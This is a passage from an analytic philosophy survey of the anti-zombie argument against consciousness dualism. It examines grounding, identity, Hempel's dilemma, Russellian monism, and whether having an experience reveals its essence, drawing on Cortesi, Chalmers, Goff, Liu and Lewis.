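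The example of water doesn't show that physics alone could imply everything else either. Chalmers is confident only that truths about water follow from the combination of physics, T, information about where and when we are, and truths about experience. We recognise water partly by its look and taste. If these are essential to the concept of water, physics implies truths about water a priori only if it also implies truths about experience.

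## Whether experiences could be entities of an ideal physics

Suppose the argument succeeds through its fifth step, so that PT entails Q a priori. Cortesi's sixth step is that an ideal reasoner would then judge each experience to be an entity that an ideal fundamental physics posits, a sum of such entities, a set constructible from them, "or something of that sort". His reason, as before, is that T rules out anything else.

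This step infers an identity between things from an entailment between statements, and that inference is not always valid. If numbers exist, we can prove that there is a prime number between 6 and 8, so PT entails this a priori. Yet nobody would conclude that the number 7 is a particle or a heap of particles. Cortesi could reply that pains, unlike numbers, begin, end and have effects, so a fairer test would use something that does too.

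### A hurricane

A tropical storm counts as a hurricane when its sustained winds reach about 119 kilometres per hour. An ideal fundamental physics would describe particles, fields and the laws they obey, but would not posit hurricanes. Still, someone who knew where all the molecules were and how they moved could work out that warm, wet air was circling a centre of low pressure at more than that speed, and if they understood the word "hurricane", they would know that there was one. P entails that the hurricane exists, and a world with those molecules, those movements and nothing else contains a hurricane.

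The hurricane is not an entity that fundamental physics posits. Nor is it the sum of its molecules, because that sum existed a month earlier, when the molecules were spread across the Atlantic, and will still exist when the storm is over. The storm also constantly draws in new air, so it is not made of the same molecules throughout. A set is an even worse candidate, because it has the same members however they are arranged, and most philosophers regard sets as abstract objects, which cannot damage a house.

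The same is true of a pain. If a patient with toothache receives an anaesthetic, the particles in the patient's brain still exist, and so do their sum and their set, but the pain has gone. The particles are now behaving differently. If the pain is physical, it must be an event, a process or a state. Cortesi's phrase "something of that sort" allows for this, and he later writes of "a suitable arrangement of fundamental physical entities".

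Even so, the hurricane may not be identical to the process in its molecules. Most of us would say that it would have been the same storm if one molecule had taken a slightly different path. But the exact process, which includes every molecule's exact path, would not have occurred. If both claims are right, the storm and the exact process are two things, because only the storm could have survived the change. Someone who favours identity can answer that the storm is a process we should describe less finely, or that we use "the same storm" loosely. Meteorologists can conclude from the entailment that a storm requires nothing besides moving air and water without settling whether the storm and the process are identical.

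### Identity, composition and function

Physicalists disagree about how an experience is related to its physical basis. Some say the two are identical, and *On the Hard Problem of Consciousness* (Grindeland, 2013) distinguishes a stronger and a weaker form of this claim. The stronger form, type identity, holds between kinds. If a certain kind of toothache is a certain kind of nerve activity, then necessarily every instance of one is an instance of the other. Token identity requires only that each particular experience be some physical event, so an octopus's pain could be a different kind of physical event from yours.

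Type identity would make the nerve activity sufficient for the toothache in every possible world, but token identity alone would not. A single event can have several properties, and the event in your nerves might hurt only because it also has a non-physical property. Token identity therefore supports physicalism only if whatever makes the event a pain is physical too.

Composition is the relation of parts to the whole they make up. Like the sum, composition cannot account for a storm or a pain without an arrangement or an activity.

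Functionalists instead distinguish a role from its realizer, the state that plays the role. Suppose that the role of pain is to register injury and make the body withdraw, and that a certain firing pattern plays this role in us. One kind of functionalist says that to be in pain is to have some state that plays the role. Pain in general is then not the firing pattern, although having the pattern is one way of being in pain. Another kind says that "pain" refers to the realizer, so pain is the firing pattern in us and perhaps something else in an octopus. On either account, P would entail that someone is in pain, so we cannot tell from the entailment whether pain is the firing pattern.

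### Weak and strong grounding

Many physicalists now say that experiences are grounded in physical facts, which means that they exist in virtue of those facts. Whether experiences are also something over and above those facts depends on whether they are weak or strong groundees, a distinction that Cortesi takes from Aleksiev's *Lightweight and Heavyweight Anti-Physicalism*. Both kinds are derivative, meaning that something else grounds them, but a strong groundee is something over and above its ground, while a weak groundee is not.

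If a water molecule is a weak groundee, then saying that the molecule exists only redescribes two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom bonded in the usual way. According to Aleksiev, Chalmers took this view of everything biological in his 1996 book. On this view, facts about elephants are different from facts about particles, but they are not "further facts".

Jonathan Schaffer, by contrast, regards the molecule as a further individual, in addition to its bonded atoms. He thinks that an ideal mind that knew all about the atoms would still need principles of composition to tell whether they made up a molecule. He supports this with a "flat world", which contains the fundamental entities of our world and nothing derivative. It would look exactly like ours but contain fewer entities. Aleksiev suspects that Schaffer and Chalmers mean different things by "molecule". The flat world lacks molecules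 in Schaffer's heavyweight sense but must contain them in Chalmers's lightweight sense.

To know whether a weak groundee exists, we need only the information in its ground, so the ground plausibly entails it a priori. A strong groundee involves new information, so its ground plausibly does not entail it a priori. This difference gives Cortesi a better reason for his step than the words "nothing else". If PT entails a priori that someone is in pain, then the pain adds no information to the physics, just as a weak groundee adds none to its ground. An ideal reasoner could conclude that the pain, like the hurricane, is nothing over and above the physical, but it would not follow that the pain is an item on the physicist's list.

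Cortesi restricts his conclusion to reductive physicalism, which treats experiences as weak groundees. Non-reductive physicalists can say that experiences are strong groundees, wholly dependent on the physical yet distinct from it. He does not try to refute them, but points out that defenders of anti-zombies wanted to argue on Chalmers's own terms, and that Chalmers's early statements, such as the one about elephants, suggest that the zombie argument was aimed at reductive physicalism. An appeal to strong grounding therefore belongs to a different debate.

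Cortesi nevertheless mentions strong grounding as an option for type-A and type-C physicalists, but they may find it hard to accept. If a strong groundee always adds information, someone who knew PT could coherently deny that anyone was in pain, and zombies would be ideally conceivable. Schaffer himself is a type-B physicalist. The option is even less attractive to someone who has already relied on CP. By CP, the flat world is possible if it is ideally conceivable, and then our physics is not enough even for molecules in Schaffer's sense. To combine strong grounding with a priori entailment, one would have to hold that the principles linking grounds to groundees are a priori. Aleksiev also remarks that Schaffer's position is so close to emergentism that most physicalists might find it too dualistic.

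| Relation between a pain and the physics | Would it make physics sufficient for the pain? | Does a priori entailment support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Type identity | Yes | It is compatible with it but does not require it |
| Token identity | Only if what makes the event a pain is physical | It is compatible with it but does not require it |
| Composition | Only together with the right arrangement or activity | It is compatible with it but does not require it |
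| Playing a functional role | Yes, if physics settles which states play which roles | It is compatible with it but does not require it |
| Weak grounding | Yes | Yes |
| Strong grounding | Yes, if the grounding principles are necessary | It counts against it, unless the grounding principles are a priori |

Schaffer argues that if the meanings of words are enough to take us from atoms to molecules, they could equally take us from neurons to misery. This would help physicalists, but Aleksiev replies that the argument assumes that neurons ground misery and that misery is a weak groundee, claims that a dualist denies. Someone who has already accepted the fifth step will not dispute those claims, but cannot cite Schaffer's argument as independent evidence for them.

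### Starting from identity

Brown reasons in the opposite direction from Cortesi, deriving the entailment from an identity. He builds the identity into the scenario by reading T as the claim that everything is identical to some physical property. He then needs to show that if a pain in one possible world is a physical property, it is that property in every world. He relies on the proof described earlier, which Kripke published in 1971 and which derives the necessity of identities from the fact that everything is necessarily identical to itself.

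The proof concerns things, not the descriptions we use for them. Mount Everest is the highest mountain on Earth, but another mountain might have been higher. This does not contradict the proof, because "the highest mountain on Earth" would then have picked out that other mountain, and Everest would still have been Everest. Kripke calls a term rigid if it picks out the same thing in every world in which it picks out anything. Brown's argument therefore works only if "pain" is rigid. If the word were short for "whatever state plays the role of pain", the firing pattern could be pain in our world and not in another.

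Even with rigid terms, the proof establishes necessity and not a priori knowledge. Water is necessarily H2O, for example, but no one could know that by reasoning alone. Similarly, if pain is a physical property in the anti-zombie world, then the physics of that world necessitates pain, but Brown would still need CP to conclude that anyone could know this a priori.

Kripke's argument also cannot support Cortesi's step, because it assumes the identity as a premise. Someone may conceive of a purely physical conscious world by supposing that its experiences depend on its particles as a storm depends on its molecules. If a storm is not identical to what goes on in its molecules, this person has not conceived of an identity, so Kripke's proof does not apply.

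### Hempel's dilemma

Any claim that experiences are entities of an ideal physics also depends on what such a physics may posit. Physicalists usually explain "physical" by reference to physics, which leads to Hempel's dilemma. Gyenis (2025) lays out the dilemma premise by premise in *Empirical structure physicalism and realism, Hempel's dilemma, and an optimistic meta-induction*. If "physical" means what today's physics posits, physicalism is very likely false, because today's physics is very likely incomplete. If it means what some future physics will posit, we do not know what physicalism means, because nobody knows what that physics will contain. It might even contain minds. If it means what an ideal physics posits, and that physics accounts for everything by definition, then whatever exists is physical by definition and physicalism is a tautology.

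Carl Hempel criticised a narrower claim, that the language of physics could serve as the language of all science, and he asked which physics the claim's defenders had in mind. Tim Crane and Hugh Mellor in 1990, and Andrew Melnyk in 1997, applied the problem to claims about what exists.

The problem matters here because P is written in the vocabulary of an ideal physics. Suppose that experience is a basic ingredient of the world, as many dualists believe, and that an ideal physics lists every basic ingredient. "Someone is in pain" is then one of the truths in P, so PT entails it a priori, but only in the way that "it is cold and wet" entails "it is wet". In this case zombies are contradictory and experiences are entities of an ideal physics, yet dualists can accept all of this. *There IS a Question of Physicalism* (2019) cites Alyssa Ney's view that if the final physics contained irreducible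 mental entities, the dualist would know that she had been right.

Gyenis responds to the dilemma by making physicalism a claim about theories instead of entities. Roughly, psychology depends on physics in his sense if any two regions of space and time with the same observable content according to physics also have the same content according to psychology. This definition doesn't require a list of physical entities, but for the same reason it leaves open what an experience is. A dualist who thinks that strict laws tie experiences to brains could also accept that psychology depends on physics in this sense.

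### The ban on fundamental mentality

Wilson (2005), in *On Characterizing the Physical*, thinks philosophers have misdescribed the problem with future physics. On Wilson's view, we know that it will be a science, that it will deal with the entities that are basic for explaining nature, and that it will not absorb everything that exists. Noam Chomsky had suggested that physics expands to take in whatever it cannot explain, as it once took in electricity and magnetism, but Wilson answers that people already regarded these as no less fundamental than the rest of physics. Physicalism is therefore not trivial, because we can still ask whether everything else is anything over and above the basic entities.

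Wilson's main worry is that physicists may one day posit conscious particles or fundamental mental forces. An account that relied on physics alone would then count these as physical, and physicalism could be true in a world that most physicalists would take to refute it. Wilson therefore adds a condition. An entity is physical if current or future physics treats it with approximate accuracy and it is not fundamentally mental, meaning that it does not individually have mentality or confer it on other things. The condition distinguishes physicalism from panpsychism, on which basic entities have mental features, and from emergentism, on which complex things such as brains have mentality as a new fundamental feature. Wilson first treated the condition as part of what "physical" means, but later argued that without it we could not use the word to state the mind-body problem and the traditional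 positions on it.

Cortesi also regards this ban as a core commitment of physicalism. If we accept it, we must drop the first option from his list, since no experience can be a basic entity of an ideal physics. An experience can at most be something complex that the basic entities make up or ground. Wilson similarly says that identity theorists, strictly speaking, identify mental states with "physically acceptable" entities that are not basic, such as properties of a brain's microscopic structure.

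The hurricane is physically acceptable in this sense. It is nothing over and above its molecules, but no molecule is a hurricane. Similarly, if a pain is nothing over and above what certain particles are doing, it does not follow that any of those particles feels pain. A physicalist can accept the fifth step, and the claim that experiences are nothing extra, without counting experience among the basic features of matter.

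Moreira (2020), in *The obscurity of the physical*, draws a more sceptical lesson from our ignorance of physics. Descartes could contrast mind with matter because he had a precise concept of matter as whatever is extended in space. Moreira argues that today's physics gives us no equally clear concept to contrast with experience, so zombies are conceivable only prima facie.

If this is right, it threatens the conceivability of anti-zombies more than that of zombies. To conceive of a zombie, we keep whatever P describes and remove experience. To conceive of an anti-zombie, we have to remove everything non-physical, so we need to know what counts as physical. In both cases, one can reply that we don't need the details of the final physics if we know what kind of truths it will contain. Chalmers relies on this reply when he says that physics describes only structure and dynamics. But that view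 of physics raises a difficulty for the derivation.

### What fills the structure

According to physics, things with mass resist acceleration and attract one another, and things with charge obey the laws of electromagnetism. Bertrand Russell and others held that physics describes only what these properties do and how they are related, not what they are in themselves. Chalmers calls the pattern of roles the structural profile of physics and the properties that fill the roles its intrinsic profile.

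Russellian monists propose that consciousness depends on the intrinsic profile. The properties that fill the roles may be simple experiences, or they may be "protophenomenal", meaning they are not experiences but constitute experiences when they combine in the right way. According to Russellian monists, when we conceive of zombies, we keep the structure of our world and forget about what fills it.

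Comparing two worlds with exactly the same physical structure shows how this affects the derivation. In the bright world, protophenomenal properties fill the roles of mass, charge and the rest, and people are conscious. In the dark world, other properties fill the same roles, and nobody is conscious. We cannot say that one world has an addition that the other lacks, because something has to play the role of mass, and each world has exactly one property that does.

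If P describes only structure and T excludes only additions, PT is true in both worlds, so the bright world contains anti-zombies and the dark world contains zombies. Step 3, which assumes that all minimal physical duplicates of our world are alike, is then false, and so is the view, held by nearly everyone in the debate, that zombies and anti-zombies cannot both be possible.

A stricter T does not obviously help. On Jackson's wording, a minimal world contains only what it must contain. Something must fill the structure, but it need not be what fills the bright world or what fills the dark world. Neither world is then minimal, so PT is true in neither. T could instead exclude every property that goes beyond structure. PT would then describe a structure that nothing fills, and it is doubtful whether relations could exist without things that stand in them.

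Step 3 is safer if P also covers the properties that fill the structure. In that case the dark world is not a physical duplicate of the bright one, but step 4 may fail. Suppose our world is the bright world, and "mass" refers to whatever property actually plays the role of mass. In the dark world, other properties, which Chalmers calls "schmass" and "schmarge", play the roles. When we consider that world as counterfactual, P is false there, so it does not show that our physics could exist without experience, and PT may necessitate Q.

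When we consider the dark world as actual, however, we suppose our own world has turned out to be like the dark world. "Mass" would then refer to schmass, P would be true, and nobody would be conscious. We cannot rule this out a priori, because we know the properties only by their roles. Zombies are therefore ideally conceivable even though PT necessitates Q. This does not violate CP, because the primary intension of "PT and not Q" is true in the dark world. Step 4 was valid only if the primary and secondary intensions of physical terms coincide.

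The table shows the results on the assumptions that our world is the bright one and that T excludes only additions.

| What P covers | Is P true in the dark world, considered as counterfactual? | Does PT necessitate Q? | Does PT entail Q a priori? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The structure alone | Yes | No | No |
| Also the properties that fill it, known only by their roles | No | Yes | No |
| Also the properties that fill it, described by their intrinsic nature | No | Yes | Possibly |

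### Whether the anti-zombie argument has the same loophole

Chalmers accepts that the zombie argument cannot exclude Russellian monism, so his full conclusion is that either materialism is false or Russellian monism is true. Frankish claims that the anti-zombie argument has no corresponding loophole. He argues that if an anti-zombie world is possible, the microphysical structure of our world is sufficient for consciousness, whatever the intrinsic nature of the properties involved.

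His claim rests on a real difference between the arguments. If structure is enough for consciousness, then structure together with any filling is also enough. But if structure alone is not enough, structure together with the right filling may still be. The zombie argument shows at best that structure alone is not enough, so it leaves room for Russellian monism.

Frankish can benefit from this difference only if he starts from a world whose structure is enough for consciousness. The bright world has our structure, contains experiences and has no additions, but the dark world shows that its structure is not enough for its experiences. Frankish can exclude the bright world because he defines an anti-zombie world as one whose microphysical features are metaphysically sufficient for consciousness. But if those features are purely structural, his first premise becomes more demanding. We have to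 conceive of pain as something that a pattern of causes and effects guarantees, whatever has that pattern. Someone who finds it easy to imagine that matter is conscious may have been thinking of matter with a nature of its own. Cutter's inconceivability argument is also against the claim that structure is enough.

Grindeland, who defends the zombie argument, raises two objections to the anti-zombie argument. The first is that it is invalid as it stands, because CP leads only from primary conceivability to primary possibility. Frankish allows his anti-zombies to have intrinsic natures, so Grindeland thinks Frankish must also show that they are possible in the secondary sense. That would take a further principle about secondary conceivability, which depends on empirical facts. Grindeland argues that we could ideally conceive of anti-zombies in this sense only if we already knew for certain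 that our consciousness is physical.

This objection works if P includes the properties that fill the structure, but it is less convincing if P is purely structural. The two intensions of a structural term plausibly coincide, unlike those of "water", which could have turned out to refer to something else. Chalmers thinks that the two intensions of phenomenal terms also coincide, in which case CP would be enough.

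Grindeland's other objection is that the two arguments may not conflict. If phenomenal or protophenomenal properties fill the structure of the anti-zombie world, that world is a case of Russellian monism, which Chalmers's conclusion allows. To get a conflict, Frankish would have to specify that the properties filling the structure are neither phenomenal nor protophenomenal. Grindeland doubts that anyone could know this with certainty, but Frankish doesn't need that certainty, because we can conceive of a situation without knowing that it is actual. Grindeland is still right that Frankish needs the specification, which again makes the premise harder to accept.

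Frankish can therefore close the loophole, but only by giving up the version of his premise that most people would find easiest to grant. Even a dualist could accept that version. A purely physical world with our world's structure might have intrinsic properties that give rise to experience, while our own world might have different intrinsic properties, with our experiences added to them.

### Two notions of the physical

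Daniel Stoljar's work suggests that people on both sides may be using "physical" in two senses. As Moreira explains, a property is physical in the theory-based sense if physical theory describes it, or if it supervenes on such properties, so that it could not vary unless they did. A property is physical in the object-based sense if it belongs to the intrinsic nature of ordinary physical objects and their constituents, or supervenes on such properties. If Russell was right about physics, the property that plays the role of mass has an intrinsic nature that is physical only in the object-based sense.

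Stoljar uses the distinction to resolve a conflict between four claims. According to the abstract of his 2001 paper, which a blog post, *explaining supervenience* (2006), reproduces, they amount to the following:

1. Physicalism can be true only if the physical truths imply all other truths a priori.
2. The physical truths do not imply all other truths a priori.
3. Unless physicalism is true, experiences have no physical effects.
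4. Experiences do have physical effects.

Claims 1 and 2 imply that physicalism is false. Claim 3 then implies that experiences have no physical effects, which contradicts claim 4. Stoljar's solution is that no single sense of "physical" makes both claims 2 and 3 plausible. In the theory-based sense, claim 2 is plausible but claim 3 is false. Claim 3 can fail in this sense if experiences depend on the properties that fill the roles in physics, because those properties have physical effects. In the object-based sense, claim 3 is plausible but claim 2 is false.

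Whether physics entails experience a priori then depends on whether P describes the intrinsic nature of matter. Chalmers doubts that even an ideal physics would describe it.

It is also unclear whether Stoljar's proposal, which Chalmers counts as Russellian monism, respects the ban on fundamental mentality. It violates the ban if the properties that fill the structure are experiences. Protophenomenal properties are harder to classify. They produce experience only in combination, so none has or confers mentality on its own, and they seem to satisfy the wording of Wilson's condition. But Wilson means the condition to exclude "proto-psychism" as well as panpsychism. Chalmers allows that we may call Russellian monism a form of physicalism, but he places it close to property dualism and expects many physicalists to reject it.

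## Whether having an experience reveals what it essentially is

If the last step of the argument is right, a toothache is nothing over and above what certain particles are doing. Yet people with toothache seem to know exactly what it is just by feeling it, and they learn nothing about particles that way. Cortesi uses this contrast to object to physicalists who call zombies inconceivable. He relies on phenomenal essentialism, the thesis that thinking of an experience by how it feels puts one in a position to grasp what it essentially is. He takes the name from Martine Nida-Rümelin, and other philosophers discuss a very similar thesis as "revelation". Cortesi's paper came out in September 2026 and does not yet seem to have received a published reply, but earlier work on revelation is relevant to most steps of its argument.

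### Cortesi's dilemma

The objection runs as follows:

1. If zombies are ideally inconceivable, each experience is nothing more than some arrangement of fundamental physical entities.
2. Concepts of experience have the same primary and secondary intension. They pick out the same thing in a world whether we take that world as actual or as a way things might have been.
3. If so, phenomenal essentialism is true.
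4. If phenomenal essentialism is true, experiences are essentially and entirely phenomenal, meaning that there is nothing to their essence besides how they feel.
5. So if zombies are ideally inconceivable, some arrangements of physical entities are essentially and entirely phenomenal.
6. Reductive physicalists should not accept that.

Premise 1 is the sixth step of the derivation. Premise 2 is Chalmers's claim about phenomenal terms, which rests on the thought that anything that feels like pain is pain. Cortesi supports premise 3 by pointing out that anyone who understands a concept can work out its primary intension a priori. The secondary intension depends on the features a thing could not lack in any world, which he equates with its essence. If the two intensions coincide, understanding the concept is enough to grasp the essence. His reason for premise 4 is that if part of an experience's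 essence went beyond the feeling, nobody could grasp that part by reflecting on the feeling alone.

Cortesi supports premise 6 with a remark by David Lewis about neurophysiology, discussed below, and with the ban on fundamental mentality. He argues that if an experience is nothing over and above its physical base, and is entirely phenomenal, then something in the base must be phenomenal too. But this does not follow, because a whole can have a property that its parts lack, as a hurricane's molecules need not be hurricanes. In the final statement of his argument, Cortesi speaks only of "suitable arrangements" of fundamental entities. The ban therefore gives little support to premise 6, which depends mostly on Lewis's remark.

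The dilemma is aimed at type-A and type-C reductive physicalists. If they accept phenomenal essentialism, they have to say that some arrangements of matter are entirely phenomenal. If they reject it, they have to explain why it seems so plausible, and they are no longer arguing on Chalmers's terms, as defenders of anti-zombies wanted to. Cortesi thinks they must reject it. He does not claim to have refuted physicalism, and he leaves open whether type-B or non-reductive physicalists could accept phenomenal essentialism.

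### The pain case and the regress

Cortesi argues for phenomenal essentialism on the grounds that, if it were false, an experience with every felt quality of an excruciating pain would not necessarily be a real pain, just as a clear, drinkable liquid is not necessarily H2O. He finds this incredible. He allows that people sometimes misjudge their experiences, and claims only that when they correctly judge how an experience feels, they grasp what it essentially is.

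Liu's *Revelation and the Appearance/Reality Distinction* separates two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that the felt quality an experience seems to have is the one it has. If "seems" refers to feeling rather than belief, this is hard to doubt, because for a pain to feel a certain way just is for it to have that quality. The second is that the essence of that quality is what it seems to be. Only the second claim is closely connected to revelation.

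The pain case supports the claim about which quality an experience has. A physicalist who thinks painfulness is a certain firing pattern can agree that whatever feels painful is a real pain in every possible world, and deny only that feeling pain shows what painfulness consists in. So someone can reject phenomenal essentialism without accepting that an agonising sensation might not be pain, unless this follows from something about intensions.

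Cortesi's other argument is a regress. Suppose the essence of an experience differs from how it appears. The appearance must still have an essence, and an appearance seems to be nothing but a way of appearing. If its essence also differed from how it appears, the same question would arise about the appearance of the appearance, and so on without end. Cortesi concludes that appearance and essence must coincide somewhere, either in the experience or in its way of appearing. If they coincide only in the way of appearing, he applies his objection to the way of appearing instead.

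Chalmers makes a similar move when he considers the possibility that premise 2 is false. If zombies are conceivable, he argues, some minimal world with our physics makes the primary intension of Q false. Physicalism might then be true of consciousness, strictly speaking, but it would be false of the properties by which we recognise consciousness. (As before, he makes an exception for Russellian monism.)

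However, the regress starts only if every appearance has to appear to someone through a further appearance. On Liu's first claim, a pain's feeling painful is not a second experience directed at the pain, and the feeling does not need to appear in some further way. The feeling must have some nature, but it does not follow that we grasp this nature by having the feeling. When a straight stick looks bent in water, its looking bent might consist in a state of the viewer's visual system that the viewer knows nothing about. Cortesi would deny this, but the regress does not show that he is right.

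### Whether matching intensions give the whole essence

The phrase "the smallest number that is the sum of two positive cubes in two different ways" picks out 1729 in every world, whether we consider the world as actual or as counterfactual, so its two intensions coincide. Yet someone can understand the phrase perfectly well without knowing which number it is. They could find out by calculation alone, so matching intensions may ensure that the answer is available a priori, but they do not ensure that it is obvious.

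Cortesi could reply that the phrase, unlike a feeling, gives us something to calculate with. But premise 3 is supposed to follow from the coincidence of intensions alone, and this reply adds a claim about feelings.

Another difficulty concerns the word "essence", which Cortesi uses broadly, without choosing between accounts of it. On the modal account, a thing's essence is a feature that it has in every possible world and that nothing else has in any. Liu (2019), in *Phenomenal Experience and the Thesis of Revelation*, prefers Kit Fine's account, on which a thing's essence is what defines it. Fine observed that Socrates necessarily belongs to the set whose only member is Socrates, although this is not part of what Socrates is. Goff, in *Real Acquaintance and Physicalism*, makes the same point about pain. Necessarily, if there is pain, then 100 × 127 = 12,700, but nobody could learn this by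 attending to a pain in the shin.

Premises 3 and 4 seem to need different accounts. Intensions record only what a concept picks out in each world, so premise 3 is most plausible on the modal account. If something is pain exactly when it feels painful, then people who know how pain feels know a feature that distinguishes pain from everything else in every world. But a thing can have more than one such feature. For example, having three equal sides and having three equal angles each distinguish equilateral triangles from all other triangles. So knowing one such feature of pain would not show that pain is entirely phenomenal, which is what premise 4 requires.

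Premise 4 is more plausible on Fine's account, because someone who knows the full definition of a thing knows everything central to it. But premise 3 then no longer follows. "Triangle with three equal sides" and "triangle with three equal angles" have the same intensions, and we cannot tell from the intensions alone which, if either, gives the definition.

### Lewis on neurophysiology

Lewis discussed revelation in 1995 under the name "the Identification Thesis". As Liu explains, Lewis thought that people ordinarily think they know exactly what the felt qualities of their experiences are. When someone tastes Vegemite, for example, they supposedly learn something that rules out every possibility in which the experience has a different quality. Lewis argued that materialists cannot accept this. If painfulness were essentially the firing of certain nerve fibres, anyone who felt pain would know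 that those fibres were firing, but people cannot make discoveries in neurophysiology just by feeling pain.

Lewis, a type-A physicalist, gave up the Identification Thesis, as Cortesi thinks such physicalists must. He kept the rest of what he took to be our ordinary conception of felt qualities. On this conception, felt qualities enable us to recognise and imagine experiences, produce reactions such as pleasure and disgust, and lead us to judge that some colours nearly match while others contrast. Physical properties can do all of this, so Lewis held that they deserve the name "qualia" imperfectly but well enough. He thought this eliminated very little, but Robert Adams replied in *Qualia* (1995) that it eliminated "much too much".

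Whether Lewis's remark helps Cortesi depends on what it means to be "in a position" to grasp an essence. If it means that an attentive person with ordinary abilities could grasp it, the remark is a strong objection to physicalists who accept phenomenal essentialism. But if it means that an ideal reasoner could, the essence need not be easy to grasp. Type-C physicalists expect that an ideal reasoner with a complete physics could connect it with pain, but they do not expect ordinary people in pain to do so.

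Lewis also thought that, if the Identification Thesis were true, many felt qualities would have to be simple, because a quality with hidden structure would have a partly hidden essence. We notice no structure in an experience of red, so on this thesis it would have none. A firing pattern has a great deal of structure, and even an ideal reasoner could not find structure in something that has none. A physicalist who accepts full revelation has to answer that people can fail to notice structure they are in a position to know about, as when an untrained listener may hear a chord as a single sound and later learn to pick out the notes.

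### Functionalism and ghosts

Lewis's remark doesn't seem to apply to some functionalists, who think the essence of pain is a role that we can describe in everyday terms, so nobody would need a laboratory to discover it. Liu argues that they cannot accept revelation either. The everyday role of pain includes its typical cause, bodily damage, but nobody could learn from a headache or a cramp alone that bodily damage causes pain. If we leave out the cause, the remaining effects, such as wincing, pulling away and wanting the experience to stop, don't single out pain. People also react in these ways to biting into a lemon, looking at a very bright light or hearing a loud fire alarm. So nobody could come to know a role that singles out pain just by being in pain.

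Liu's argument matters to anyone who hopes to derive experience from physics, because functionalism is the best-developed account of how one could do so. The argument suggests that functionalists should follow Lewis and reject full revelation. It does not show that functionalism is false, because being in pain may not reveal everything that pain is.

Goff presents a related challenge in *A priori physicalism, lonely ghosts and cartesian doubt* (2011). A "ghost" in his sense has all the experiences of a human being but no body or brain, and there is nothing to its nature except consciousness. Goff argues that if ghosts are conceivable, both analytic functionalism and the physicalism of David Armstrong and Lewis are mistaken. These views explain the concept of pain by the causal role of pain, and it is hard to see how a being that consisted only of experience could have a state with that role.

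Ghosts threaten one way of deriving experience from physics, but not the claim that physics entails experience, because that claim allows for experience without physics. A physicalist who derives "if PT then Q" in another way, or reaches it through CP, can therefore accept that ghosts are conceivable.

### Whether an a priori link requires similar concepts

Physicalists could try to avoid the dilemma by saying that we can grasp one essence in two ways, as a feeling when we introspect and as brain activity when we do neuroscience. Type-B physicalists often say something like this. Cortesi denies that the reply is available to people who call zombies inconceivable, because they think an ideal reasoner could infer experience from physics. He holds that such an inference is possible only if physical concepts and concepts of experience present things in recognisably similar ways. Concepts of experience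 present only how things feel, so the concepts of an ideal physics would have to present something very close to feelings. Most physicalists would find that too much like panpsychism.

Cortesi says in a note that he assumes this principle about similarity on intuitive grounds. Equal-sided and equal-angled triangles are a problem for it. We think of lengths and angles differently, and someone can notice that a triangle's sides are equal without considering its angles. Yet Euclid proved that a triangle has equal sides if and only if it has equal angles. Goff uses a similar pair, having three sides and having three angles, and says we can see that they go together because we understand what each is. On this explanation, two concepts can present things differently and still have an a priori link.

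Cortesi could answer that lengths and angles are both spatial, while neurons and pains have nothing comparable in common. This reply is reasonable for the example, but it narrows the principle to the claim that no non-phenomenal concepts entail phenomenal ones a priori. Anyone who accepts that claim, and agrees that the concepts of physics are not phenomenal, can conclude without mentioning essences that zombies are conceivable. Type-A and type-C physicalists already reject that conclusion, so they have no reason to grant the claim. The principle also fails for someone who learns indirectly, through CP, that PT implies Q, since they do not compare the two sets of concepts.

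Liu's argument against the identity theory suggests that an a priori link may even help physicalists. Liu assumes that two truths cannot both capture the core of a property's essence if they are conceptually independent, meaning that neither can be derived from the other. One possible counterexample is the pair of truths that light is an electromagnetic wave and that light is made of photons. Liu replies that a complete physics might let us derive one from the other, in which case they are not independent.

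A type-C physicalist can say the same about "pain is *this* feeling" and "pain is this firing pattern". If an ideal reasoner could infer one from the other, both could capture what pain is, and people in pain could know one without knowing the other. Liu's assumption is a bigger problem for type-B physicalists, who hold that neither truth follows from the other a priori. In *Revelation and physicalism*, Trogdon (2017) reaches a similar conclusion on different grounds, arguing that the direct argument from revelation against physicalism fails, but that revelation may undermine the usual type-B strategy, which tries to explain the gap between physics and experience by the special character of our concepts.

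Type-C physicalists still lack a derivation that avoids a functional analysis of pain, but phenomenal essentialism does not make that problem worse.

### Partial revelation

Physicalists might accept a weaker thesis, on which an experience reveals only part of its essence and the rest could be physical. Miranda-Quiroga (2025) argues that revelation does not give us access to all the essential facts about felt qualities, such as what grounds them and what they dispose us to do. Goff (2020), in *Revelation, consciousness+ and the phenomenal powers view*, discusses the difficulty that causal powers raise for believers in revelation. We do not seem to find by introspection that experiences are essentially causal, so defenders of full revelation are under pressure to accept that experiences have no effects. According to Roelofs (2020), in *Consciousness, Revelation, and Confusion*, panpsychists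 who think our consciousness is made up of simpler consciousness need some revelation to argue against physicalism, but too much would count against their own view.

Goff nevertheless defends full revelation, because he thinks it explains two facts about our knowledge. First, someone in agony after losing a leg can be completely certain of feeling like *that*, while nobody can be equally certain that there is a laptop on the desk. Second, we know a priori that the experience of red is more like that of orange than that of green. Goff thinks both facts make sense if we are so closely related to our experiences that having them reveals their natures.

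He objects that partial revelation would not explain the certainty. Suppose someone in agony grasps only one aspect of it. If they are closely related only to that aspect, they should be certain only that the aspect is present, not that they are in agony. But if they are closely related to the whole agony, it is unclear why they can grasp only one aspect.

The triangles suggest an answer. Someone who vividly imagines a triangle with equal sides has the whole figure in mind, but may notice only the sides. Goff could say that this person can then work out the angles. That would suit a type-C physicalist, who thinks an ideal reasoner with a complete physics could likewise work out the rest of pain's essence from what we notice about it.

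Another of Goff's objections applies only to physicalists who concede that zombies are conceivable. Suppose pain were the stimulation of two kinds of nerve fibre, and introspection revealed one of them. It would then be a priori that pain is at least partly physical, which these physicalists deny. They can therefore allow introspection to reveal only structural or causal facts about pain. Type-A and type-C physicalists do not have this problem, because they want an a priori link. But they need introspection to reveal enough about pain for an ideal reasoner to connect it with physics, and not so much that we would all have made the connection already.

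Cortesi can also reply to partial revelation that hurting seems to be part of the essence of pain, and ask how that part could be physical. If physicalists say that we know the whole essence of hurting, they face the dilemma again. To avoid it, they have to say that we grasp even this essence only in part, for instance by knowing how hurting resembles and differs from other feelings.

### Whether introspection misleads us

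In a 2011 book, Derk Pereboom proposes that introspection may represent experiences as having qualities they lack. Adams (2013) describes two of his examples in *Consciousness, Physicalism, and Panpsychism*. In one, members of a fraternity show a new student a razor, blindfold him and tell him they will draw it across his throat. They use an icicle instead, and for a split second he believes he is in pain. In the other, a dentist hides the needle from Pereboom's daughter and says he will drop bits of cold water into her mouth. Afterwards she says she didn't like the drops much, but they didn't hurt.

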